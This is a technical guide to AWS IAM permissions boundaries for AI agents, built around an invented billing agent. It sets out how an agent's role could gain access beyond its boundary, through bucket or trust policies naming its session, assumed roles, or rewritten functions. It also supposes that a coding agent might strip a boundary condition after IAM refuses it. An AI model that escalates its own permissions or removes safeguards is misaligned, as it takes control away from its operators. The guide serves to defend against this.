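All of this applies within a single account. If the contracts were in another account, IAM would evaluate the request in both accounts, and both evaluations would have to allow it. According to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*, the evaluation in the agent's own account covers its permissions policies and whatever limits them, including the boundary. Tenable adds that the boundary is included whichever principal the resource's policy names.

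### Functions and roles with their own permissions

A boundary applies to one role, and the refund function runs under a different role from the agent's. The agent's boundary therefore determines only whether the agent may call the function. IAM checks the function's own requests against the policies of the function's role. If the function records each refund in a payments table, the agent's call adds an entry to that table even though the agent has no access to it.

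The refund tool is meant to allow this, but the function's code and its own role set the limits on what the agent can do through it. With the same boundary, an agent has much less power if the function checks each refund against the original invoice than if it pays any amount to any account. To find out what the agent can do, someone has to read the code of each function it may call and the policies of the role that function runs under.

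Access to a second role gives an agent more than access to a function does. A function does only what its code provides for, whereas software that assumes a role can make any request that the role's permissions allow. The boundary on the agent's first role plays no part in evaluating those requests. (The second role may have a boundary of its own.)

Software assumes a role by calling `sts:AssumeRole`, which is not among the seven actions in the billing agent's boundary. Each role also has a trust policy, a resource-based policy that specifies who may assume it. If a second role's trust policy names the billing agent's role, the agent's boundary still applies and IAM refuses the request. If the trust policy names the agent's session, or has a wildcard principal that matches it, the exception described above should apply. Trust policies on powerful roles should therefore get the same check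 as bucket policies. In its guidance on agents, AWS recommends SCPs that explicitly deny agents permission to assume the roles of human operators. AWS also warns that "role chaining", in which software uses one role to assume another, can make it hard for investigators to tell an agent's actions from a person's.

An identity can also get around its boundary by creating other identities. AWS illustrates this in its manual with an administrator, María, who lets a colleague named Zhang create users. Zhang's own boundary allows no S3 actions, but María requires every user he creates to have a different boundary, which does allow S3. Zhang can therefore create a user who can open S3 files that he can't. AWS comments that María "effectively trusts Zhang with access to Amazon S3".

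The deployment tool from month 10 would have put the billing agent in Zhang's position, able to write a function's code and choose its role. The company's boundary prevents this because it allows neither `lambda:CreateFunction` nor `iam:PassRole`. If the company ever needs the deployment tool, adding those two actions would weaken the boundary considerably, because the agent could then run code with the permissions of any role it can pass to a function.

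### Why an explicit deny is stronger

A boundary can contain Deny statements as well as Allow statements. The formula subtracts D last, after adding T, so a request that matches a Deny statement is forbidden however the role got its permission. When a bucket policy names the session, a request can succeed without an Allow in the boundary, but a matching Deny there still blocks it.

AWS illustrates the difference between explicit and implicit denies with an example user named Nikhil. His boundary explicitly denies every action on a bucket of logs and doesn't mention Secrets Manager, the AWS service that stores passwords and keys. If someone edits the log bucket's policy to let Nikhil add files, he still can't add them. But he can read a stored secret if someone edits its policy to let him, because the boundary denies access to the secret only implicitly, by not allowing it, and an implicit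 deny doesn't limit a grant that names the user.

The billing company could protect the legal team's contracts in the same way, by adding a statement to the agent's boundary that denies every S3 action on the contracts bucket. The agent could then not read the contracts even if the bucket's policy granted its session access. However, a list of denied resources covers only what its author thought of, so it would miss a sensitive bucket created later. The boundary's Allow statements handle a new bucket better in one respect, because anything they don't mention is outside the boundary. It makes sense to use both, with Deny statements for the few resources the agent must never access.

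Granting more permissions cannot override an explicit deny, so if the agent later has a legitimate reason to read a contract, someone must edit the boundary. An explicit deny in the agent's boundary also doesn't affect the refund function or a second role, because their requests don't use the agent's role.

### A side effect of NotPrincipal

Adding a boundary to a role can also remove access that the boundary allows. This happens if a resource-based policy has a statement that combines the effect Deny with the NotPrincipal element, which is meant to deny access to everyone except the principals it lists. The billing company's finance team might use such a statement to close the invoice bucket to everyone but the agent. AWS warns that such a statement always denies access to a role or user that has a permissions boundary, even one listed as an exception.

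The chain of principals explains this too, because the finance team can list the account, the role and the session as exceptions, but not the boundary principal, which no policy can refer to. The Deny statement therefore matches the boundary principal, and one matching Deny is enough to block the request. In the billing example, the invoice tool would fail on its first day, although the permissions policy and the boundary both allow it to read invoices. The failure exposes no data, but an engineer who noticed that the tool worked without the boundary might be tempted to remove the boundary.

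AWS advises against using NotPrincipal in new policies and recommends a Deny statement with a condition instead:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": [
    "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices",
    "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/*"
  ],
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/billing-agent"
    }
  }
}
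```

The condition compares the ARN of the role behind the request with the one in the policy. The two match for the billing agent, so the Deny doesn't apply to it, with or without a boundary. The Deny does apply to everyone else, including the people who maintain the bucket, so a real policy would probably list their roles as well. Before adding a boundary to an existing role, an administrator should check whether the policies on the resources that role uses contain NotPrincipal.

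### How firm the ceiling is

A permissions boundary limits what a role can gain through changes to its own permissions policies, as derived above. It doesn't limit everything an agent can do in an account, because AWS's manual documents permissions that an implicit deny in a boundary doesn't limit. AWS's guidance for agent builders therefore overstates the limit when it calls a boundary "a maximum permission ceiling that can't be exceeded" even if someone modifies the agent's policies. The guidance doesn't mention the exceptions, so an engineer who reads only the guidance has no reason to look at bucket policies.

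The manual isn't entirely consistent either. AWS accurately defines a boundary there as the maximum that an identity's own policies can grant, but then says on the same page that Shirley, the user in the first section's example, "can never perform operations in any other service". That claim is too broad, because Nikhil, further down the page, can read a secret in a service that his boundary doesn't mention, and nothing in the rules would stop Shirley from doing the same if the secret's policy named her.

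The table below shows how the rules apply to the invented billing agent after month 12. Its policies still allow `s3:*` on all buckets, its boundary allows the seven billing actions, and no session policy or SCP applies. The refund function's own role allows it to write to the payments table.

| Request | Policies that matter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads an invoice | Permissions policy and boundary both allow it | Allowed |
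| The agent deletes an invoice | Permissions policy allows it, boundary does not | Refused |
| The agent reads a contract, and the bucket policy names its role | Boundary does not allow it | Refused |
| The agent reads a contract, and the bucket policy names its session | Bucket policy is enough by itself | Allowed |
| The agent reads a contract, the bucket policy names its session, and the boundary has a Deny for that bucket | Explicit deny overrides the bucket policy | Refused |
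| The refund function, called by the agent, writes to the payments table | Function's own role allows it, and the agent's boundary does not apply | Allowed |

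## Deciding what the boundary should allow

In the invented billing example, the seven actions in the boundary determined which of the agent's later tools worked. The company has to choose those actions at launch, when half of the tools don't exist yet. It can do so in five steps:

1. List the agent's present tools and those it is likely to gain within a stated period.
2. List the actions and resources that each tool needs.
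3. Mark the actions that the agent must never have.
4. Write the boundary.
5. Count the headroom, and narrow the boundary if there is too much.

### Listing the tools and what they need

The stated period should end at the company's next planned review of the boundary, because nobody has to guess further ahead than that. AWS recommends quarterly reviews of agent roles, so a three-month forecast would often be enough. The billing company plans for a year. It counts a future tool as likely only if a team has asked for it and can describe what it will do, and three tools qualify.

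| Tool | Expected | Actions it adds | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice tool | At launch | `s3:GetObject` | Invoice bucket |
| Account tool | At launch | `dynamodb:GetItem`, `dynamodb:Query` | Customer table |
| Email tool | At launch | `ses:SendEmail` | Billing address |
| Refund tool | Within a year | `lambda:InvokeFunction` | Refund function |
| Report tool | Within a year | `s3:PutObject` | Reports folder in the invoice bucket |
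| Record-editing tool | Within a year | `dynamodb:UpdateItem` | Customer table |

The company expects the report tool to get the month's invoice numbers from the customer table, so the only new permission it plans for is saving the finished report. The engineer who builds the tool in month 5 has it get the numbers by listing the bucket instead, and the tool fails because the company didn't plan for that permission.

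For the second step, AWS publishes reference tables that list each service's actions, the resources they apply to and the conditions a policy can put on them. Engineers should look up every call a tool makes, because one call can need several permissions. According to AWS's tables for DynamoDB, restoring a table from a backup requires eight permissions, including one to delete items. A tool that edits records through PartiQL, a query language similar to SQL, needs `dynamodb:PartiQLUpdate` rather than `dynamodb:UpdateItem`. The descriptions of the actions are also worth reading, because an action can do more than its name suggests. For example, `dynamodb:UpdateItem` creates a record if there isn't one yet.

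If the agent is already running, its activity log can help. AWS's *Security best practices in IAM* recommends IAM Access Analyzer, a service that generates a policy from the actions a role has used. This policy is a useful check on the list but a poor boundary by itself, because the log leaves out any tool the model hasn't called yet and may include calls the model made by mistake or because of an injected instruction.

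### Marking the actions the agent must never have

The agent has no use for most of the actions missing from the table. A few would be dangerous even if a future tool needed them, mainly those that change permissions or destroy what the company would use to recover from a mistake.

AWS's reference tables make the first group easy to find because they give each action an access level, one of which is "Permissions management". In DynamoDB, this level covers `dynamodb:PutResourcePolicy`, which attaches a policy to a table and could open that table to others. In SES, AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Simple Email Service v2* gives this level to three actions that create, change or delete the policies on a sending address or domain.

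The access levels don't help with the second group. `dynamodb:DeleteBackup` and `dynamodb:UpdateContinuousBackups`, which can switch off a table's continuous backups, have the level "Write", but so does the harmless-looking `dynamodb:UpdateItem`. Somebody has to judge the "Write" actions one by one.

The list of forbidden actions should stay short, because removing an action later means reversing a decision that someone described as permanent. The billing company leaves `dynamodb:DeleteItem` off the list because a later tool might erase customers' data at their request. It also leaves off `sts:AssumeRole`, which AWS suggests that agents call to get narrower credentials for each tool. The boundary will neither allow nor explicitly deny these two actions.

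### Writing the boundary

The company's boundary, with invented names and account number, looks like this:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadInvoices",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "WriteReports",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
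      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/reports/*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "CustomerRecords",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "dynamodb:GetItem",
        "dynamodb:Query",
        "dynamodb:UpdateItem"
      ],
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-central-1:111122223333:table/example-customers",
        "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-central-1:111122223333:table/example-customers/index/*"
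      ]
    },
    {
      "Sid": "BillingEmail",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ses:SendEmail",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ses:eu-central-1:111122223333:identity/example.com",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "ses:FromAddress": "billing@example.com" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "RefundFunction",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "lambda:InvokeFunction",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:eu-central-1:111122223333:function:example-refund"
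    },
    {
      "Sid": "NeverChangePermissions",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "iam:*",
        "lambda:AddPermission",
        "lambda:UpdateFunctionCode",
        "s3:PutBucketPolicy",
        "s3:PutBucketPublicAccessBlock",
        "dynamodb:PutResourcePolicy",
        "dynamodb:DeleteResourcePolicy",
        "ses:*IdentityPolicy"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
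      "Sid": "NeverDestroyRecords",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "s3:DeleteBucket*",
        "s3:DeleteObject*",
        "s3:BypassGovernanceRetention",
        "dynamodb:DeleteTable",
        "dynamodb:DeleteBackup",
        "dynamodb:UpdateContinuousBackups"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NeverOpenContracts",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:*",
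      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-contracts",
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-contracts/*"
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The "Sid" is an optional label for the reader. "ReadInvoices" lets the agent read any file in the invoice bucket. "WriteReports" covers only the reports folder, because permission to write anywhere in the bucket would let the agent overwrite an invoice. S3 replaces an existing file when someone saves another under the same name.

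"CustomerRecords" lists the customer table and its indexes, which order the table in other ways, such as by email address. The account tool needs both if it searches by anything other than the table's main key. AWS's *IAM policy to grant access to a specific DynamoDB table* uses the same two resources.

"BillingEmail" permits sending email from the company's domain on the condition that the sender is the billing address. Without this condition, the agent could also send email as the chief executive, for example. AWS recommends the condition for companies that have registered a whole domain but want to restrict who can send as whom. "RefundFunction" permits calls to only one Lambda function.

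"NeverChangePermissions" denies every IAM action and the actions in other services that change who may use a resource. It includes `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` because an agent that could rewrite the refund function would gain the permissions of that function's role. The wildcard in `ses:*IdentityPolicy` matches all three SES actions mentioned above. A wildcard is less risky in a Deny statement than in an Allow statement because, if it matches too much, the extra actions are refused.

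"NeverDestroyRecords" protects the stored files, the tables and the backups. "NeverOpenContracts" keeps the agent out of the legal team's bucket, even if that bucket's policy grants access to the agent's session.

At first, the three Deny statements change almost nothing, because everything they list is already missing from the Allow statements. They matter if a resource-based policy grants the agent something directly, as the previous section explained, or if someone later edits the boundary. For example, if an authorized engineer replaces the three DynamoDB actions with `dynamodb:*` on all tables, the agent could delete individual customer records but still couldn't delete a table or a backup.

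AWS advises putting broad limits on the role and its boundary, and using the session for limits that depend on a single operation. For example, the boundary can restrict the agent to the customer table, but it can't determine which customer the agent is currently serving.

### Counting the headroom

The tools need four actions at launch, and the boundary allows seven. The agent doesn't yet have the other three permissions (`lambda:InvokeFunction`, `s3:PutObject` and `dynamodb:UpdateItem`), but it could gain them without anybody changing the boundary.

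The headroom changes whenever the tools do. It falls to two when the company adds the refund tool in month 3, to one with the report tool in month 5 and to zero with the record-editing tool in month 8. When the company retires the report tool in month 12, the headroom goes back up to one, although the boundary hasn't changed.

The number of actions is a poor measure of danger. Of the four actions needed at launch, three only read data and the fourth sends email. The three in the headroom write files, change customers' records and pay out money. The count also doesn't reflect which resources an action covers, so the headroom would still be three if "WriteReports" covered the whole bucket. A company should look at each item in the headroom as well as the total.

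A good test, from AWS's 2026 guidance on agents' access, is to assume that an agent may use any permission it has and ask how far the damage would reach if it acted outside its intended purpose. With `dynamodb:UpdateItem`, the agent could change any field of any customer's record, perhaps including bank details. The company could use DynamoDB's `dynamodb:Attributes` condition, which restricts access by field, to limit updates to names and addresses. This would make the headroom safer without removing any actions from it.

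How much headroom to leave depends on the harm a mistake in either direction would do. If the boundary is too tight, new tools fail until somebody changes it, a recurring problem that a later section covers. If it is too loose, the role can collect permissions that nobody has thought about, which is the problem the boundary was supposed to solve. The headroom can differ between actions. For example, allowing `s3:ListBucket` on the invoice bucket would have avoided the delay in month 5 and exposed little, because the agent can already find invoice numbers in the customer table and read every invoice. It makes sense to be fairly generous with reading data of this kind and to allow writing, deleting or spending only for a tool that someone has planned.

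### A list of allowed actions or broad access with denials

The billing company's boundary lists what the agent may do. The alternative is to allow nearly everything and deny the exceptions. *AWS Permission Boundaries for Dummies*, a guide from the security company FireMon, warns that a boundary with only a Deny statement blocks everything, because it allows nothing. Its author at first thought such a boundary would block only the action it named. The usual remedy is to add a statement that allows all actions, which the author admits to doing at times.

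AWS's model boundary for a company's staff is a milder version. It allows every action in S3, CloudWatch, EC2 and DynamoDB, then denies access to one bucket of logs and one production server. The advantages for human users are that the policy is short, whoever writes it doesn't need to know what each person's work involves, and it rarely gets in the way. The boundary in AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary*, a guide for companies with many accounts, similarly allows all actions in five services, in a statement labelled "OverlyPermissiveAllowedServices".

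The drawbacks are greater for an agent with only a few tools. If the billing company had allowed `s3:*` and `dynamodb:*`, the headroom at launch would have included 77 DynamoDB actions and more than 100 S3 actions, minus the few the company denied. The headroom would also have grown automatically whenever AWS added an action to either service.

A complete list of denials is also hard to write. Suppose the company allows `dynamodb:*` but denies `dynamodb:DeleteItem` to prevent the agent from deleting customer records. The agent can still delete records with `dynamodb:BatchWriteItem`, which writes or deletes several items at once, or with `dynamodb:PartiQLDelete`. It can delete all of them with `dynamodb:DeleteTable`. Whoever writes the denials has to know every action that has the effect they want to prevent. With a list of allowed actions, an omission breaks a tool, and somebody notices.

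Broad access with denials is still reasonable for an agent whose work nobody can predict, such as one that helps engineers investigate faults across an account. Even then, a company could allow only read-only actions and deny access to the buckets and tables that hold sensitive data.

### Named resources or tags

The boundary above identifies resources by name. It could instead use tags, which are labels that people attach to resources. AWS suggests this for agents, using the `aws:ResourceTag` condition to restrict access to resources tagged for agent use. The billing company might tag the customer table with "agent" and "billing", and allow the three DynamoDB actions on any table with that tag.

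Tags suit a company that creates resources often. If it gives each new client a separate table, a boundary that lists tables by name needs an edit for every client and will eventually reach its size limit. With tags, the script that creates the table can also add the tag.

The drawback is that anyone who can tag a table can make it accessible to the agent, perhaps without knowing that the boundary depends on the tag. The agent itself must not be able to do this, so the forbidden actions should also include `dynamodb:TagResource` and `dynamodb:UntagResource`, as well as `dynamodb:UpdateAbacStatus`, which changes the account's setting for tag-based access control.

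Not every action supports the tag condition either, so tags are safer for deciding what to allow than what to forbid. AWS's tables list the condition for most actions on DynamoDB tables but not for `dynamodb:DeleteBackup`. If an Allow statement requires a tag for that action, the condition doesn't match because the tag is missing, and IAM refuses the request. A Deny statement that forbids deleting any backup tagged "production" will never match for the same reason, so it will never protect a backup.

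The billing company has one bucket and one table, so it has no reason to use labels. Names are easier to check because a reviewer can tell what the policy covers by reading it, without searching the account for labels.

### One boundary for each agent or one for several

AWS's earlier post on boundaries recommends grouping them by business function, such as analytics or system automation, and letting developers choose from them. A central team then has only a few policies to understand, and a new agent can start work without waiting for someone to write a new boundary.

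A shared boundary has to allow everything that any of its agents needs, so each agent gets more headroom. Suppose the billing company adds a second agent, which reminds customers about unpaid invoices. It needs four actions to read invoices, send email, and add and delete entries in a table of payment plans. Two of these are already in the billing agent's boundary, so a boundary for both agents would allow nine actions. Each agent would need four of them at launch. The billing agent's headroom would rise from three to five, and it could gain the ability to delete payment plans, which has nothing to do with its work.

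A change to a shared boundary also affects every role that uses it. If the reminder agent later needs access to customers' phone records, and the shared boundary is edited to allow it, the billing agent's role could then be given that access too. AWS avoids this in a scheme for outside companies that work in its customers' accounts. According to AWS's *Understanding permissions*, nobody can edit a boundary in that scheme once AWS has registered it. A company that wants different permissions registers a new boundary and asks each customer to attach it. A central team could similarly write a second version of a shared boundary and move agents to it one at a time.

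A shared boundary can also set different limits for different identities. AWS's example boundary contains the variable `${aws:username}`, which IAM replaces with the name of the user making the request, so people can change only their own passwords and keys. Similarly, if each agent's role is tagged with its team's name, the boundary can restrict the agent to a bucket whose name contains that team's name. The company then has to control who can change the tag, because changing it changes the limit.

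A separate boundary seems the better default for agents that act without approval. The main argument for sharing one is that developers create many similar roles, but most companies have far fewer agents than roles. Sharing makes more sense for agents that do the same work on different data.

### Limits on length and number

A role can have only one boundary, of at most 6,144 characters. This limit appears in both AWS's earlier post and its current list of quotas. According to the list, white space doesn't count and the limit can't be increased. The billing agent's boundary uses about 1,500 characters, a quarter of the limit.

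A role can now have 20 managed policies besides its boundary by default, up from the ten given in the post. AWS (2026) raised the limit in August, and a company can ask for up to 25. At the default, a role's managed policies can total nearly 123,000 characters, 20 times the maximum length of its boundary. If a role has a long list of grants, its boundary can't repeat them all, and AWS advises against trying.

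If a boundary is too long, AWS suggests removing duplicate permissions, which doesn't change what the policy allows. Replacing actions with a wildcard also shortens the policy, but it can allow actions the agent doesn't need. For example, writing `dynamodb:*Item` instead of `dynamodb:GetItem` and `dynamodb:UpdateItem` would save 24 characters but allow five more actions, two of which can delete records. If the permissions an agent needs won't fit in 6,144 characters without such wildcards, the agent probably has too many jobs, and the company should consider dividing it into several agents with separate roles.

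An account can usually hold enough policies to give each agent its own boundary. The default limits are 1,000 roles and 1,500 customer-written managed policies, so giving every role its own boundary would still leave 500 policies for other uses. In May, AWS (2026) raised the maximum for each from 5,000 to 10,000.

### Agents that use a role and agents that create roles

AWS's advice on which roles should have a boundary appears inconsistent. Its earlier post recommends boundaries for the roles that developers create and advises against putting them on the developers. Its guidance for agent builders recommends them on all agent roles. The two agree only if an agent is more like something a developer has made than like a developer.

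The earlier post's objection is that developers do so many different things that a list of their permissions may not fit in one boundary. AWS prefers to restrict developers with ordinary policies and SCPs. A single application's role has a narrower purpose, so its boundary can be short.

An agent that only uses tools is like the application. The billing agent's role has a specific purpose. Engineers decide what to grant it, and the boundary limits their power to hand out permissions. For this kind of agent, both pieces of advice lead to a boundary on its role.

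The answer is different when a coding assistant runs under a developer's own role. AWS points out that a boundary on that role would restrict the developer as well as the assistant. It says boundaries work best on roles that a company creates specifically for agents, which is compatible with the earlier post.

The earlier advice is incomplete for an agent that creates roles, which is more like a developer. A boundary limits the new roles, but the agent's own role needs a limit too. AWS lists the lack of one as a common mistake, because an agent that can change IAM policies could then increase its own permissions. The objection about space is also weaker for an agent than for a person, since a company can give an agent one narrow job.

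AWS's guide for companies with many accounts shows how to limit both. It describes a role for CloudFormation, a service that creates resources from a template. The role has the administrator's policy attached, but its boundary limits which actions it can take. One allowed action is creating roles, provided each new role has the same boundary. Every role it creates therefore has that boundary, and so does every role that those roles create in turn. None of them can get more permissions through its own policies than the first role could. This didn't hold in the earlier example of María and Zhang because the boundaries differed.

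A company that copies the CloudFormation boundary for an agent should know that it lets the agent's role change the trust policy of any role whose path begins with "app/", regardless of that other role's boundary. If an administrator put a powerful role without a boundary under that path, the agent could let others assume it.

It is often better to keep role creation away from the agent that does the daily work. AWS's scheme for outside companies separates the two. In AWS's example, a company that processes data in a customer's account gets temporary permissions to create servers, a bucket and a role, and the new role's boundary covers only the continuing work, such as starting the servers and reading the input. If the billing company still wants its deployment tool in month 10, it could give that tool to a separate agent or an ordinary release process with its own bounded role. The billing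 agent, which reads customers' emails all day and is the easier target for prompt injection, would keep its seven actions.

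## Making the boundary compulsory and testing that it holds

The boundary in the previous section limits the billing agent's role to seven actions, but anyone with the right IAM permissions can remove or edit it. An engineer who can attach `s3:*` to the role may well have those permissions, and removing the boundary would fix her broken tool faster than asking for an exception. The limit holds only if the people and programs that can widen the role can't remove, replace or edit its boundary.

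A company needs four protections to achieve this:

- IAM refuses to create a role, or to change a role's permissions policies, unless the role has an approved boundary.
- IAM refuses requests to remove the boundary or to exchange it for one that nobody has approved.
- IAM refuses changes to the text of the boundary policy.
- Somebody outside the agent's team and its deployment process owns the boundary.

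The check on roles uses `iam:PermissionsBoundary`, a condition key (a property of the request that a policy can test). Its value is the ARN of the role's current or proposed boundary policy. A policy can compare this value with an approved ARN.

### María, Zhang and Nikhil

AWS explains most of this in its manual through an example in which an administrator, María, lets her colleague Zhang create users. Each IAM action for users in the example has a matching action for roles, such as `iam:CreateRole` for `iam:CreateUser`.

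María writes two boundaries. XCompanyBoundaries is for the users Zhang will create, and the previous section described its broad access to four services. The other boundary is for Zhang himself and has four statements:

- "CreateOrChangeOnlyWithBoundary" allows Zhang to create users, add and remove their permissions policies, and set their boundaries, but only if the boundary is XCompanyBoundaries.
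- "CloudWatchAndOtherIAMTasks" allows routine work, such as creating access keys for users other than María. Without that exception, Zhang could create keys for María's user and act as the administrator. A company with several administrators would have to exclude them all.
- "NoBoundaryPolicyEdit" denies changes to both boundaries. IAM can store several versions of a managed policy and applies the one marked as the default, so the statement covers creating a version, deleting a version and choosing a different default, as well as deleting the policy.
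- "NoBoundaryUserDelete" denies removing the boundary from any user, including Zhang.

Zhang's permissions policy allows every IAM action. The condition still limits him because it is in his boundary, and he can do only what both the policy and the boundary allow. If María had put the conditional Allow in a permissions policy next to `iam:*`, it would have had no effect, since one matching Allow is enough to permit an action.

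Zhang then tries to create a user for Nikhil with two ready-made policies, one for full access to IAM and one for reading S3, but forgets María's instruction about the boundary. IAM refuses the request. Zhang goes back, selects XCompanyBoundaries and succeeds. Nikhil can read S3 and change his own password, but the boundary stops him from creating users or editing his own policies, even though one of his policies grants full IAM access. Forgetting is probably the most common reason for a missing boundary, and the condition turns that mistake into an immediate error.

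In the example, Zhang can still widen the permissions of some identities that have no boundary. He can't write new versions of a managed policy, because his boundary doesn't allow `iam:CreatePolicyVersion`, but he can change which stored version is the default for any managed policy except the two boundaries. If an identity without a boundary uses a policy that has an older, broader version, he can make that version the default. The gap exists because the condition covers attaching a policy but not changing the default version of one already attached. It would be wider for engineers who may also create versions. A company can close the gap by letting its engineers change only policies whose names mark them as the agent's, and by never attaching those policies to a role without a boundary.

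### What AWS's sample policies cover

In its blog post on when to use boundaries, AWS offers a shorter policy for developers. It allows only one action, `iam:CreateRole`, and only if the new role has the approved boundary. It denies removing that boundary or changing its versions.

The sample doesn't grant permission to attach policies, so a developer with only this policy can create a role but can't give it any permissions. AWS tells readers to add whatever else their developers need. A company that adds `iam:AttachRolePolicy` without repeating the condition lets its developers attach any policy to any role in the account, including roles that have no boundary. The sample also denies `iam:DetachRolePolicy`, which doesn't protect the boundary, because that action removes only permissions policies.

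*How to guide AI agents to use your IAM permission boundaries*, an article on AWS's community site, re:Post, instead uses a Deny statement that blocks six role actions unless the role has the approved boundary. This is more reliable than a conditional Allow in a permissions policy, because no other policy can override a Deny.

| Protection | María's policy for Zhang | Blog sample | re:Post policy |
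|---|---|---|---|
| Create an identity only with the boundary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attach or write permissions policies only if the identity has the boundary | Yes | No | Yes |
| Set only an approved boundary on an existing identity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deny removal of the boundary | Yes | Yes, for the named boundary | No |
| Deny new versions and changes of default version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deny deletion of the boundary policy | Yes | No | Yes |

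"No" means the sample has no rule about that action. IAM would still deny the action unless another policy allowed it, but engineers who manage roles often have such a policy.

The omission in the re:Post policy is the most serious for an agent. Suppose the billing company used that policy, and an engineer with broad IAM permissions removed the boundary after month 12. She couldn't attach more policies to the role, because it would no longer have the boundary. But the role would immediately be able to perform all 183 actions that the boundary had blocked.

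The re:Post article also uses the name PlatformPermissionBoundaryPolicy for both this policy and the boundary that new roles must have. The policy it prints contains only Deny statements and, as FireMon's guide warned, a boundary like that blocks everything. A company that copies it as a boundary has to add Allow statements for the actions it wants to permit.

### A policy for the billing agent's engineers

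The billing company can combine the strengths of the three samples in a policy for the engineers who extend the agent (the names are again invented):

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyRolesWithTheBoundary",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "iam:CreateRole",
        "iam:AttachRolePolicy",
        "iam:DetachRolePolicy",
        "iam:PutRolePolicy",
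        "iam:DeleteRolePolicy"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": {
          "iam:PermissionsBoundary":
            "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/billing-agent-boundary"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NeverRemoveOrReplaceABoundary",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary",
        "iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary"
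      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NeverEditTheBoundary",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "iam:CreatePolicyVersion",
        "iam:DeletePolicy",
        "iam:DeletePolicyVersion",
        "iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/billing-agent-boundary"
    }
  ]
}
```

The policy grants no permissions, so the engineers need another policy for their ordinary work. IAM also denies requests involving a role with no boundary, because the condition key then has no value and `StringNotEquals` treats a missing value as different from the approved one.

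AWS's samples let people set a boundary on an existing role if that boundary is approved. The billing company denies this completely because its engineers have no reason to do it. The difference matters more in a company with several approved boundaries. AWS's blog post shows a condition that lists two and lets developers choose between them, so a role's real limit is the looser one.

A boundary also belongs to a role, not the agent, so an engineer who can run the agent under a different role can avoid the boundary without changing it. The company should therefore restrict `iam:PassRole` to a short list of named roles that have boundaries.

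### Who owns the boundary

Under each of these policies, somebody can still change the boundary. In AWS's division of duties, developers maintain their applications' roles and policies, and a central team maintains the boundaries. At the billing company, the central team could be a two-person security team, as long as neither person also builds the agent's tools.

The deployment process needs the same restrictions as the engineers. Many companies describe their cloud resources in code, and an automated pipeline creates or changes them whenever somebody merges a change. If the boundary's text is in the agent's code repository and the pipeline's role can edit policies, an engineer can add a tool, its grant and a looser boundary in a single change. A reviewer focused on the tool may approve all three. The company should keep the boundary in a separate repository with its own pipeline, and attach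 the policy above to the agent pipeline's role.

The billing agent itself can't interfere, because its boundary denies every IAM action.

### Coding agents that write infrastructure code

A coding agent may write the code that defines another agent's role. According to AWS re:Post, it often leaves out the required permissions boundary because it was trained on public examples of AWS infrastructure code, most of which don't use boundaries this way. IAM then correctly denies the request to create the role, but a developer can spend hours debugging the failure.

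The article's remedy is a "skill", a text file that a coding agent reads when it works on IAM roles. The file gives the boundary's ARN, requires it on every role and user, and shows where to put it:

| Tool | Where the boundary goes |
|---|---|
| CloudFormation | The `PermissionsBoundary` property of each role |
| SAM, AWS's format for serverless applications | The `Globals` section, which covers every function in the file |
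| CDK, AWS's library for defining resources in a programming language | The stack or stage, which covers every role inside it |
| Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp | The `permissions_boundary` argument of each role |

SAM and CDK need the most care because they create some roles automatically. If a developer defines a Lambda function in SAM without mentioning a role, SAM creates one, and a reviewer who searches the file for roles won't find it. The `Globals` setting applies only to roles that SAM creates, so if the developer chose a function's role, that role keeps its own boundary, or lack of one. For Terraform, which has no setting that covers all roles, the article suggests a shared module that always includes the boundary, or an automatic check that rejects any role without one.

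A skill file makes mistakes less likely, but the model may misread it or another instruction may override it, so the condition in IAM has to enforce the boundary. A coding agent that deploys its own code therefore needs the same Deny statements on its role as the engineers have on theirs. Otherwise, the agent might remove the condition when IAM refuses its request.

### Roles that outside companies create

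When a company buys an agent instead of building one, the vendor needs a role in the customer's account. AWS (2025) introduced temporary delegation, the scheme for outside companies mentioned in the previous section, in November 2025 for setting up such products.

According to AWS's *IAM temporary delegation*, the vendor sends a request listing the permissions it wants, and the customer approves or rejects it. Approval gives the vendor temporary credentials that last at most 12 hours. The vendor can't receive any permission that the approver lacks. The vendor can use the credentials to create a role that outlasts them, but it must attach a boundary to that role.

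The vendor submits the text of this boundary to AWS beforehand, and AWS reviews it and registers it under a name that includes the date. Nobody can edit a registered boundary, so a vendor that wants a different limit has to send a new request, and the customer decides again.

All the vendor's customers share the same boundary text, so it can't name the billing company's invoice bucket and will probably be looser than one the company would write for itself. Vendors may also use certain AWS managed policies. AWS can change these policies, as the accidental `s3:GetObject` grant of 2021 showed, so a boundary that relies on one may not stay fixed.

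AWS's *Initiate a temporary delegation request* says the approver sees an AI-generated summary of the temporary permissions, with links to the exact policies and the boundary. The approver should read the boundary, since it describes what the vendor's role could do next year. AWS says the boundary guarantees that the role's effective permissions will never exceed what the approver saw. That is true of permissions from the role's own policies, but a bucket policy that names the role's session can still grant more, as explained earlier.

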